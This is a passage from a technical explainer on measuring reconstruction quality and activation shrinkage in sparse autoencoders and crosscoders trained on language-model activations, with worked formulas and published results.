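The choice probably matters little for the SAEs of Chaudhry and colleagues, at least on text like their training data, because their encoder satisfies the simplest version of the zero-residual condition. Shin and Kim's encoder does not satisfy this condition, but any offset it leaves already counts against their score. Using a residual-variance score on data unlike the training text is riskier, because the offset could be large without changing the score.

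Duc and Sawada argue for leaving the offset out. They imagine two simulations of a river, one wrong by a constant and the other by random noise, with both errors as large as the standard deviation of the observed flow. Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is 0 for both, even though subtracting the constant would make the first one perfect. They define a version of the score that excludes the constant error, which gives 1 for the first simulation and 0 for the second. In their error model, this version is the residual-variance formula.

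The argument is reasonable if someone will make the correction. But if the SAE's raw output replaces the activation inside a language model, the later layers receive the offset too, so the total-error formula is the better choice. Reporting b² next to either score lets readers convert one into the other.

### Hydrology's dispute over the baseline

Because models of strongly seasonal rivers can easily beat the observed mean, some hydrologists want a different baseline. Gupta and colleagues list five publications, from 1978 to 2007, that recommended a seasonal or long-term climatological mean instead. Against a seasonal mean, a model gets no credit for simulating high water in spring and low water in winter, so it has to predict, for example, how one spring differs from other springs.

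Others keep the observed mean as the baseline. Duc and Sawada report that Legates and McCabe recommended a seasonal mean in 1999 but found in 2012 that the right benchmark depends on the type of river. Since this would make the score more complicated to use, Legates and McCabe suggested staying with the observed mean. Duc and Sawada think the score needs no benchmark, and they interpret a score of zero as meaning that the errors are as strong as the variation in the observations. They still warn against comparing scores across different kinds of flow, because a stronger signal gets a higher score for the same amount of noise.

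*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models it examined lay along a single direction, largely because some tokens have very large norms. An SAE that tracks this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

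The 33% figure is close to what a stricter baseline would give. This baseline is exactly right along the dominant direction and equal to the mean in every other, so its squared error is the variance outside the dominant direction. Almost none of the SAE's error lies along the dominant direction, so the SAE's error is about a third of the baseline's. The SAE is still more accurate, but by much less than one would expect from the 99.96% figure.

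A dominant direction also makes the mean offset look small, because b² has the same inflated variance in its denominator. In the Qwen example, an offset equal in length to the standard deviation of everything outside the dominant direction would give a b² of only about 0.001. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar problem in rivers with very variable flow, where a model tuned for Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency may have large errors in total water volume.

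The baseline also depends on which data the mean is taken from. Duc and Sawada point out that a forecaster can't know the observed mean until all the observations are in. Delisle and Tan avoid this problem by using the mean of the training activations, but this can make an SAE look better than it should on new data. If the mean has moved by half a standard deviation, the denominator of the unexplained fraction grows by a quarter, so a value of 0.20 becomes 0.16.

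### Centred and uncentred denominators

A more basic choice for SAEs is whether to subtract a mean at all. An uncentred score divides the squared error by avg ‖x‖², the average squared length of the activations. Its baseline is a reconstruction that outputs zero for every token, which is usually easier to beat than the mean. The two denominators are related by:

avg ‖x‖² = σ² + ‖x̄‖²

Suppose the squared length of the mean is 9, the variance is 1 and the average squared error is 0.2. For the same SAE, the unexplained fraction is then 0.2/1 = 0.2 with the centred denominator and 0.2/10 = 0.02 with the uncentred one.

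Duc and Sawada object to uncentred ratios because adding a constant to both the observations and the simulations improves the score. A hydrologist could raise the score by measuring water levels from a lower zero point. The zero point of an activation is less arbitrary, since later layers read the whole vector, including its mean. But a single decoder bias can supply that mean for every token, so reconstructing the mean shows very little about the dictionary.

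The Gated SAE paper's formula for γ, avg ‖x̂‖² / avg(x̂ · x), is also uncentred. If the SAE rebuilds the mean exactly, the squared length of the mean enters both the numerator and the denominator and pulls the ratio towards 1. Take SAE B from the previous section, with α = 0.75, ρ = 0.90 and a centred γ of 0.83, and again let the variance be 1 and the squared mean 9:

uncentred γ = (α² + 9) / (αρ + 9) = 9.5625 / 9.675 = 0.99

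Without centring, a shrinkage of 17% looks like 1%. Rescaling the raw reconstructions by the uncentred γ lowers the squared error by only 0.0013, compared with 0.0225 for rescaling the centred reconstructions, because it also stretches a mean that was already correct.

The table repeats the calculation for the same SAE with means of different sizes. The centred figures would be 0.2125 and 0.83 in every row.

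| Mean length ÷ standard deviation | Uncentred unexplained fraction | Uncentred γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2125 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.0033 | 0.998 |
| 15 | 0.0009 | 0.9995 |

Ratios this large do occur. Simon and colleagues found a ratio below 1 in GPT-2 but higher ratios in two protein models, about 8 in a middle layer of ESM3 and about 15 in AlphaFold3. They first normalised each token's activation, so the ratios for raw activations may differ. Language models seem less affected than protein models, but even a ratio of 1 hides more than half of the shrinkage in this example.

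An error in the mean can not only hide shrinkage but make it look like expansion. If the SAE with a squared mean of 9 reconstructed that mean 5% too long, its uncentred γ would be 1.04. A researcher would conclude that the reconstructions were slightly too large, even though their variation around the mean was still 17% too small.

The main comparison in the Gated SAE paper still stands. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found γ clearly below 1 for baseline SAEs and close to 1 for Gated SAEs trained on the same activations. When the mean is right, an uncentred γ falls below 1 only if the centred one does too, so the baseline SAEs very probably did shrink their reconstructions. Their true shrinkage may have been larger than the published values suggest, and an uncentred γ near 1 is weaker evidence than a centred one that the Gated SAEs had none. Comparisons between layers or models are less reliable,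 because a layer with a larger mean will show less shrinkage even if its SAE shrinks reconstructions just as much.

The problem goes away if researchers subtract the mean activation before training, as in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). The centred and uncentred formulas then agree on the training data, apart from any offset the SAE adds. For an SAE trained on raw activations, the running totals in the previous section are enough to compute the centred γ.

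## Shrinkage caused by a sparsity penalty

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, calculated how much an L1 penalty weakens latent activations in a simple case and then looked for the effect in a small language model. They found that reconstructions were clearly shorter than the original activations. However, an imperfect SAE should produce reconstructions that are too short even without a penalty, so part of that gap isn't shrinkage in the sense of γ.

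### How much activation a latent loses

Wright and Sharkey divide the squared error by the number of coordinates, d, and write c for the weight of the penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²/d + c(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Suppose a token contains one feature with strength g, and the SAE has a latent whose direction matches it exactly. If the latent's activation is a and nothing else is active, the reconstruction is wrong by g − a, and the loss on that token is:

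(g − a)²/d + ca

The slope with respect to a is −2(g − a)/d + c, which is zero when:

a = g − cd/2

The latent therefore loses a fixed amount, cd/2, however strong the feature is. In Wright and Sharkey's experiments c was 0.002 and d was 512, so cd/2 was 0.512. A feature of strength 10 would keep 95% of its strength and a feature of strength 1 would keep 49%. A feature weaker than 0.512 would vanish, because latent activations can't be negative. With the loss function from the first section, which doesn't divide by d, the latent loses λ/2.

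The feature's frequency doesn't appear in the formula because tokens without the feature contribute nothing to either term. This ignores the biases and assumes that features don't interfere with one another.

The same effect occurs in the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a form of regression that adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. When the predictors are at right angles and have length one, the lasso subtracts a constant from the size of every coefficient and sets the small ones to zero. A ReLU latent can do this with a negative encoder bias. Chaudhry and colleagues treat an SAE as a fast approximation to the lasso, since the encoder estimates in one step the activations that a lasso solver would find by iterating.

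Shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty, and other ways of enforcing sparsity don't cause it. Suppose the penalty is a fixed λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. Turning a latent on then reduces the squared error by g² and adds λ to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss when g is above √λ. Once the latent is on, a larger activation adds no further penalty, so the best value is g itself. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives the common SAE activation functions from penalties in this way, with ReLU coming from an L1 penalty and JumpReLU and TopK from penalties on the number of active latents.

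### The measurements on Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey trained one SAE on the output of each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 2,048 latents and was trained for six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. The average ratio of the reconstruction's length to the original activation's length was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

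To see how much of this they could repair, they froze the encoder, removed the penalty and retrained parts of the decoder. Freezing the encoder kept each token's set of active latents unchanged. When they also trained the encoder, many more latents became active, which defeated the purpose of the SAE.

They measured the improvement using squared error and the perplexity gap, which is how much worse the language model's next-token predictions get when reconstructions replace the original activations.

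| What they retrained | Cut in squared error | Cut in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (more training with the original loss) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| One scale per latent | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| One scale per latent, and the decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scales, decoder bias and directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The third row gives an upper limit on how much error a single rescaling could have removed. This retraining could have divided every latent by γ and adjusted the decoder bias, which would have removed both the mean term and the conditional bias. If the retraining converged, as Wright and Sharkey report, those two terms together made up at most about 6% of the squared error, averaged over layers. The rest was directional error and a much smaller amount of error that could be removed only by scaling each latent differently.

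Changing only the scales reduced the perplexity gap by a larger percentage than it reduced the squared error. So shrinkage seems to account for a larger share of the harm to the model's predictions than of the squared error.

### How much of the missing length is shrinkage

A length ratio below 1 is weak evidence of shrinkage. When γ is 1, α equals ρ, as in the earlier PCA example. If there is also no mean offset, α is the square root of R², so an SAE that explains 75% of the variance should produce reconstructions with about 87% of the original spread.

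Wright and Sharkey's ratios after retraining fit this account. They retrained the scales, bias and directions without any penalty, but the ratio stayed below 1 in the first five layers:

| Layer | L0 | Ratio before | Ratio after | Before ÷ after | Cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 0.91 | 3% |
| 2 | 17 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 0.92 | 5% |
| 3 | 46 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 0.91 | 12% |
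| 4 | 39 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 6 | 81 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 0.99 | 12% |

They suggest that the remaining gap may come from features that the encoder misses and from other errors that the decoder can't repair. That is probably right, but even a well-scaled SAE should have such a gap if it is imperfect. In layers 4 and 5, retraining restored less than half of the missing length.

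Dividing the ratio before retraining by the ratio after gives a rough estimate of γ. If α equals ρ after retraining, and retraining barely changed ρ, the quotient is close to α/ρ for the original SAE. By this estimate, the reconstructions in the first five layers were 7–9% too small, rather than the 11–16% implied by the raw ratios. The estimate is rough because the published ratios measure lengths from zero and average over tokens, while α pools deviations from the mean.

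The ratio can also miss a problem. In layer 6, the reconstructions had almost exactly the right length, but retraining reduced the error by 12%, more than in any other layer. Retraining could change directions as well as scales, so the problem may not have been shrinkage. A large mean could also have hidden some shrinkage, as in the previous section.

### Regression dilution

Wright and Sharkey describe another reason for weak latent activations, unrelated to the penalty. Features that aren't at right angles interfere with each other, so the encoder gets a noisy measure of each feature's strength. In regression, noise in a predictor pulls its fitted coefficient towards zero, an effect called regression dilution.

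Suppose a feature's strength varies with variance 1 and the encoder receives that strength plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The coefficient that minimises squared error is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The output then has variance 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.8, so α is √0.8, or about 0.89. The correlation ρ is also about 0.89, and γ is exactly 1. The output is smaller than the true strength, but making it larger would amplify the noise along with the signal.

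Regression dilution contributes to the directional error, and only shrinkage caused by the penalty contributes to the conditional bias. This is a good reason to measure γ as well as reconstruction length. Rescaling fixes the penalty's effect, but reducing dilution requires a less noisy encoder.

### Strength and frequency

The formula g − cd/2 predicts that weak features lose a larger proportion of their strength, and that a feature's frequency does not affect this proportion. Wright and Sharkey tested both predictions in layer 5 by looking at how much retraining scaled up each latent. They used the version that also retrained the directions.

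The prediction about strength held up fairly well. The correlation between the learned scale and the logarithm of a latent's average activation was −0.71, so weaker latents tended to need more scaling up. The correlation almost disappeared, at −0.08, when the increase in activation was measured as an amount instead of a ratio. A fixed loss per latent would produce this pattern.

Contrary to the prediction about frequency, latents that fired more often needed more scaling up. The correlation between the scale and the logarithm of frequency was 0.79, or 0.65 after controlling for strength. Regression dilution doesn't explain this either, because Wright and Sharkey expected it to affect rare features most, and retraining the decoder can't undo it.

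Part of the explanation may be the decoder bias, which the simple derivation leaves out. Suppose the feature is present on a fraction p of tokens and training can also adjust the bias. The bias rises to make up for some of the missing activation, which lets the latent fall further. Solving for both gives:

a = g − cd / (2(1 − p))

The loss is 0.517 instead of 0.512 for a feature active on 1% of tokens, but 0.73 for one active on 30%. This effect has the right sign but is too small to matter except for the most frequent features, so it can't account for the whole correlation. Interference between features that occur together is another possible cause.

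### Why γ should be 1 without a penalty on magnitudes

The single-feature derivation assumes that features don't interfere, but there is an exact result for a whole SAE that doesn't need this assumption. Imagine multiplying every latent activation by the same number k, and moving the decoder bias so that the mean reconstruction stays where it was. The centred reconstruction v becomes kv. If A is the average over tokens of the total latent activation, f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ, then the part of the loss that depends on k is:

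avg ‖kv − u‖² + λkA

An L1 SAE can make this change by multiplying its encoder weights by k and adjusting its biases. No latent switches on or off. If training has reached a minimum, a small change in k must not lower the loss, so the slope at k = 1 is zero:

2 avg ‖v‖² − 2 avg(u · v) + λA = 0

The centred γ is avg ‖v‖² / avg(u · v), and avg ‖v‖² is s². Rearranging gives:

1/γ = 1 + λA / (2s²)

γ is exactly 1 when there is no penalty (λ = 0), however poor the reconstruction is. An L1 penalty forces γ below 1. For example, if λ is 1, the total activation averages 20 and the reconstructions have variance 100, then 1/γ is 1.1 and γ is about 0.91.

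The formula uses only quantities that are easy to log during training, so it can also be used to check whether training has finished. If the measured γ on the training data differs from the predicted γ, either the SAE isn't at a minimum or the loss contains another term that depends on magnitudes, such as weight decay.

Changing the data can move γ in either direction. In the regression dilution example, the coefficient of 0.8 was right for noise of variance 0.25. If new text doubles the noise variance to 0.5, the output variance rises to 0.96 while its covariance with the true strength stays at 0.8, and γ becomes 1.2. If the noise disappears, γ falls to 0.8. Neither case involves a penalty, so a researcher who finds γ below 1 on unfamiliar text should also measure it on the training distribution before attributing the low value to the L1 penalty.

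### Longer activations shrink less

If the penalty weight λ stays the same, layers with longer activations have proportionally less shrinkage, even though their stronger latents incur a larger penalty. Each latent loses λ/2 regardless of its strength, so multiplying all the activations by ten makes the proportional loss about ten times smaller. To keep the same proportional shrinkage, λ has to grow in proportion to the length of the activations.

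Training code often adjusts for the length of the activations. In most of their baseline runs for the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the squared error by the average length of the activations so that settings would transfer better between sites. This makes the amount lost to shrinkage proportional to that average. Chaudhry and colleagues instead rescale every token's activation to the same length before training.

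Penalty weights from different papers are therefore comparable only if the losses use the same normalisation. Even within the Gated SAE paper, the baseline and Gated SAEs used different normalisations, so comparing them at similar L0 is safer than comparing them at the same λ.

### Gated SAEs

The L1 penalty in a Gated SAE applies only to the part of the encoder that switches latents on or off, so training can scale up the latents' strengths without increasing the penalty. The argument above then applies with λ = 0, so γ should be 1.

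Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this in practice. On neuron activations from a one-layer language model, Gated SAEs had γ close to 1 at every sparsity, while γ for the baseline L1 SAEs fell further below 1 as the penalty grew. Their results for Pythia-2.8B, a larger model from the same family as Pythia-70m, cover 54 SAEs of each type:

| Where the activations come from | Baseline γ, median | Baseline γ, range | Gated γ, range |
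|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 0.82 | 0.55–0.93 | 0.985–1.007 |
| MLP outputs | 0.93 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.993–1.012 |
| Residual stream | 0.96 | 0.92–1.02 | 0.991–1.008 |

The baseline SAEs seem to shrink attention outputs much more than the residual stream. The difference could be real, but the published γ is uncentred, so a large mean in the residual stream would produce the same pattern. A large mean is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between the baseline and Gated columns.

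The effect of the penalty is clearest at sites with many SAEs. For attention outputs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Google language model, the baseline γ fell from 0.895 to 0.715 as the penalty weight rose ninefold and L0 dropped from 330 to 11. Over the same range, 1/γ − 1 rose less than fourfold, from about 0.12 to 0.40. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a heavier penalty also reduces the total activation A that it acts on. The 13 Gated SAEs at that site had γ between 0.99 and 1.04.

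In other Gemma-7B results, several baseline SAEs on the residual stream had γ well above 1, including values of 1.26, 1.61 and 2.18, and one Gated SAE had 2.56. An L1 penalty can't make reconstructions too large at a minimum of the loss, so these values must have another cause. Unfinished or unstable training is a likely one, as most of the latents in those three baseline SAEs never fired, and the paper describes difficulties with dead latents and with resetting them during training. An error in the mean could also raise an uncentred γ.

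An uncentred γ above 2 means the squared error is larger than if the SAE output zero for every token. But the SAE with γ = 2.18 recovered 96% of the language model's performance, on a scale where replacing the activations with zero scores 0% and keeping the original activations scores 100%. Perhaps a few tokens with very large errors accounted for most of the average, while most reconstructions were reasonable.

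### Curing shrinkage without changing the directions

Gated SAEs reconstruct better than L1 SAEs at the same L0, which may be because they avoid shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this explanation on the one-layer model. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained baseline SAEs and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's activation. The resulting SAE has the same architecture as a Gated SAE and no longer shrinks its reconstructions, but it keeps the directions learned under the L1 penalty.

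This "rescale and shift" version recovered slightly more of the language model's performance than the baseline did, but most of the gap to the Gated SAEs remained. The paper concludes that most of the benefit of Gated SAEs comes from learning better encoder and decoder directions.

Another experiment in the paper supports this. Gated SAE training includes an extra reconstruction made from the penalised activations, and the standard method prevents the error of that reconstruction from changing the decoder. Letting it change the decoder reduced performance, which suggests that the L1 penalty can harm the dictionary as well as weaken the latents. Such harm would appear in the directional error, and later rescaling would not remove it.

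The algebra also suggests that correcting shrinkage should bring only a modest gain. For an SAE with ρ = 0.8 and γ = 0.715 (the lowest γ in the Gemma-7B series above), the conditional bias is 0.8² × 0.285², or 0.052, and the directional error is 0.36. Even with shrinkage this severe, rescaling removes only about 13% of the squared error. The test on the one-layer model measured recovered performance instead of squared error, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the gap between a baseline SAE and a better one.

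### Other types of SAE

The same reasoning predicts γ close to 1 for most of the newer designs:

- **TopK SAEs** keep the same k latents on top when all the encoder's outputs are multiplied by the same positive number, so training is free to find the best scale. The small extra term that revives dead latents could shift γ slightly.
- **BatchTopK SAEs** choose the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a training loss with no penalty on magnitudes, but replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold when the SAE is in use. That changes which latents are active and could move γ a little away from its value in training.
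- **JumpReLU SAEs** also leave the scale free. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, while all the other parameters learn purely from reconstruction error.

Direct measurements for these three types are hard to find, even though Karvonen and colleagues include γ in their evaluation code. The closest evidence for TopK comes from Chaudhry and colleagues, who divide the average L1 norm of the reconstructions by that of the activations. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m with 128 active latents, this ratio was 0.954 and explained variance was 0.904. The square root of 0.904 is 0.951, so the reconstructions were about the size expected if γ = 1. This is only a rough check, because the ratio measures sizes from zero and isn't the same as α.

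By the same comparison, the penalty may account for less than half of the magnitude loss they report for L1 SAEs, which was up to about 25% at an L0 of about 22. Their TopK SAEs explained 68% of the variance with 16 active latents and 76% with 32. An SAE that explains this much variance should lose 13–18% of the magnitude even with no shrinkage.

Chaudhry and colleagues' own design reduces the L1 penalty on the most active latents and adds a small penalty on squared activations. They intend it to remove shrinkage, and they prove that an idealised version removes the part due to the L1 penalty. But at an L0 of about 128, the design's ratio was 0.876 and its explained variance was 0.854. At that explained variance, γ = 1 would give a ratio of about 0.92, so some shrinkage probably remained. The penalty on squared activations also raises the loss for large activations, and the practical version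 never reduces the L1 penalty to zero.

The test on artificial data is less informative. Both designs had a ratio of about 0.996, even though some of the SAEs explained only about half of the variance. All the features share a strong common direction, and the published recipe implies a mean activation about nine times as long as the standard deviation. A ratio measured from zero will be close to 1 for almost any SAE that reconstructs such a large mean correctly.

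*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports γ for SAEs trained on models that play board games. It tests p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and replaces each activation f in it with fᵖ, gradually lowering p from 1 towards 0. This improved γ about as much as a Gated SAE did. The scaling argument explains why, since the term λA in the formula becomes λp times the average sum of fᵖ, which goes to zero as p does. γ was about 0.98 for chess but 0.80 for Othello, which the paper suggests may be due to differences between the models or their data.

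A threshold also removes a distortion that does not always show up in γ. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy example in which interference produces encoder outputs around 0 when a feature is absent and around 2 when it is present. A ReLU latent that outputs zero for everything below 1 also subtracts 1 from every larger input, so it has to double the remainder to get the average right. Inputs of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 then become 1, 2 and 3. The average is correct, but the weak activations are too weak and the strong ones too strong. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 passes all three through unchanged.

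The JumpReLU paper compares three designs that should all have γ near 1. At the same L0 on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs. Shrinkage probably explains very little of these differences, so they must come mainly from which latents each design activates, how accurately it sets their relative strengths, and which directions it learned.

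## Shrinkage that differs between features

Even when γ is 1, individual latents can be too weak or too strong, because γ is an average over all latents that the strongest ones dominate. This happens in practice with an L1 penalty, which subtracts a fixed cd/2 from a latent's strength and so shrinks weak latents by a larger proportion. Part of the resulting error counts as directional error, where few people would look for suppression.

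### Two features with one γ

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strengths of 5 and 1, and always appear together. The SAE has a perfectly matching latent for each, and the penalty lowers both activations by 0.512, the amount that Wright and Sharkey's settings imply.

| | Strong feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| True strength | 5 | 1 |
| Latent activation | 4.488 | 0.488 |
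| Share of strength kept | 90% | 49% |
| Activation after the best single rescaling | 5.049 | 0.549 |

The formula for γ gives:

γ = (4.488² + 0.488²) / (5 × 4.488 + 1 × 0.488) = 0.89

Dividing both activations by 0.89 lowers the squared error by 61%, from 0.524 to 0.206. The strong latent is now slightly too strong, and the weak one still has only 55% of its proper strength. Murphy's split classifies the remaining 39% as directional error, although both directions are perfect and suppression caused all of the error.

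If the pair is present on some tokens and absent on the rest, centring doesn't change γ or either percentage, because subtracting the means scales the activations and the reconstructions by the same amount.

For perpendicular latents like these, 1/γ is the average of the multipliers that would undo each latent's shrinkage, weighted by the latents' squared activations. Here the multipliers are 1.11 and 2.05, and the weak latent has only 1.2% of the weight. The error left after a single rescaling depends on how far the multipliers are from their average, so it disappears only if every latent has shrunk by the same proportion.

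Uneven shrinkage also distorts comparisons between latents. The strong feature is 5 times as strong as the weak one, but its latent is 9.2 times as active.

### Three nested corrections

A researcher can correct the strengths at three levels of detail. Each level includes the coarser ones as special cases, so moving to a more detailed level cannot raise the error on the data used for fitting, as long as the decoder bias is treated the same way at every level.

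| Correction | Numbers to fit | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for the whole SAE | 1 | Differences between latents |
| One factor per latent | One for each latent | Differences between tokens for the same latent |
| One factor per latent per token | One for each active latent, on every token | Wrong choices of active latents, and wrong or missing directions |

A single factor removes the conditional bias and nothing else.

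With one factor per latent, the reconstruction becomes x₀ + k₁f₁d₁ + … + kₘfₘdₘ. Finding the factors is an ordinary linear regression with one unknown per latent. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, each factor has its own formula:

kᵢ = avg(fᵢ dᵢ · (x − x₀)) / avg(fᵢ²)

This repairs the two-feature example completely, but only because each feature always has the same strength. Suppose the weak feature has strength 1 on half of its tokens and 3 on the other half. Its latent then outputs 0.488 and 2.488. The best factor is 1.24, which turns these into 0.60 and 3.08 and removes 69% of that latent's error. The rest remains because the penalty subtracted the same amount from both values, so no single factor can correct both. Adding 0.512 whenever the latent is active would. This is one reason to fit a shift as well as a scale, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did in their test on baseline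 SAEs.

The scaling argument from the previous section also works for one latent at a time. Multiply latent i's encoder weights and encoder bias by a number close to 1 and leave everything else alone. At a minimum of the L1 loss, this can't lower the loss, so:

avg(fᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)) / avg(fᵢ²) = λ avg(fᵢ) / (2 avg(fᵢ²))

The left side is the proportional increase in latent i that would reduce the squared error most if no other latent changed. In the two-feature example, it is 0.11 for the strong latent and 1.05 for the weak one. The formula holds even when features interfere. Tokens where the latent is inactive add nothing to either average on the right, so its firing rate has no direct effect. When λ = 0, the right side is zero for every latent, so an SAE with no penalty on magnitudes should have no average shrinkage, either in any single latent or overall.

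Overlap between directions is another reason why one factor per latent may not be enough. Suppose two latents are active together and the cosine of the angle between their directions is c. If an exact lasso solver chose their activations and kept both of them active, each would lose:

λ / (2(1 + c))

When the directions are perpendicular, each latent loses λ/2. If λ/2 is 0.512, each latent loses 0.34 when c is 0.5 and 1.02 when c is −0.5. The same latent therefore loses different amounts depending on which other latents are active, and a fixed factor can't account for this variation. An SAE only approximates the lasso, so its losses won't match this formula exactly.

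It is unclear how much of the directional error in real SAEs comes from uneven shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey's per-latent scales removed about 6% of the squared error on Pythia-70m, so the uneven shrinkage that such scales can correct accounts for at most about that much of the error there.

### Refitting the strengths on every token

Gao and colleagues used the most detailed correction to check whether TopK avoids shrinkage. Their SAEs took as input residual stream activations from GPT-2 small or models in the GPT-4 family, each scaled to length one. For each token, they ran the encoder to find the active latents. They then held that set and the decoder fixed and adjusted the active latents' strengths to minimise the squared error, without letting any become negative.

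Written out, the refit looks for non-negative strengths a that minimise:

‖x − x₀ − (sum of aᵢdᵢ over the active latents)‖²

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) solves this problem for language-model SAEs with a standard non-negative least squares routine. A refit can reduce an active latent to zero but can't activate one that the encoder left inactive.

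Refitting changes nothing if the encoder has already found the best activation strengths for its chosen latents. Gao and colleagues found that it tended to raise activations in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the L1 penalty had suppressed them. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller, with no overall tendency to raise or lower activations. Refitting noticeably improved both the squared error and the language model's predictions for both types. It closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so the ReLU SAEs had other faults besides weak activations.

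Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small artificial model that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The model learned to represent 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and refitted the strengths on 5,000 activations not used in training.

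| | L1 SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Cut in squared error from refitting | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in active strengths | +22.5% | −0.05% |

Bal describes the first result as recovering 91.2% of the L1 SAE's "reconstruction gap", which is the SAE's own squared error. Gao and colleagues use "gap" for the difference between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so Bal's figure can't be compared with their finding that refitting closes only part of that gap.

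The same kind of comparison can be made from the errors that Bal reports for these settings, averaged over three training runs, which are 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the percentages in the table apply to these averages, refitting lowers them to about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. The L1 SAE would then have a lower error than the TopK SAE even with both refitted, which is quite different from the result on language models. One possible reason is that an L1 SAE can use more latents on the activations that need them, while a TopK SAE can use at most four on any activation.

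The toy model also makes refitting look unusually effective. With four active latents in eight dimensions, refitting their strengths by least squares would remove about half of an error that pointed in a random direction. With 32 active latents in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, it would remove about 4%. An activation in the toy model contains on average only about 1.1 of the 22 well-represented features, so four latents are usually more than it needs. The 91% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to large SAEs.

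The change in average activation strength is better evidence of shrinkage than the drop in error. The TopK SAE's error fell by 65% while its average strength hardly changed, so refitting must have raised some activations and lowered others by similar amounts. Bal attributes the improvement to imperfect training, which had not found exactly the best strengths.

A more basic limit is that the encoder estimates all the strengths in one step instead of searching for the best combination for each token. Researchers call the resulting loss the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that this kind of encoder must have such a gap, even when the correct sparse code is recoverable in principle. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and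 trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

A per-token refit therefore corrects both the suppression caused by the penalty and the encoder's errors in setting strengths. Attributing the whole improvement to suppression would imply 65% suppression in a TopK SAE that has essentially none.

Even reselecting the active latents may not be enough. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced SAE encoders with FISTA, an iterative solver for lasso problems, and kept the SAEs' dictionaries frozen. This still performed worse than a method that used FISTA with a dictionary it had learned itself. The paper concludes that the SAE's dictionary was the bottleneck in that comparison.

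### Latent scaling in crosscoders

Per-latent factors can also show when shrinkage has led researchers to the wrong conclusion about a feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used these factors to study crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. Each latent has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If a latent's vector for the base model has length zero, researchers may conclude that the feature appeared only during chat training.

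The L1 penalty alone can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, because it penalizes the lengths of both models' vectors. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, and the penalty reduces each by up to 0.512. The chat model's contribution falls to 0.488 and the base model's to zero. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at half strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

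Their test, latent scaling, takes the latent's chat vector and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations y:

β = avg(f d · y) / (avg(f²) ‖d‖²)

They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the base value by the chat value. In the example, the ratio is 0.5, the correct relative strength. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model.

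The formula treats each latent alone, whereas Wright and Sharkey's refit adjusts all the scales together. β can therefore also pick up other features that occur at the same time and point in similar directions. Dividing by the chat model's β corrects for some of this.

A high ratio can result from complete shrinkage or from the base model's decoder rebuilding the same feature from other latents, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. To tell the two apart, they repeat the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. The missing feature should still be in the base model's error if complete shrinkage has occurred, or in the reconstruction if other latents have rebuilt it.

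An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, both with an L0 of 100, were trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only. Most of them failed the test, which required an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Some had error ratios of about 0.5. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, and their error ratios were close to zero.

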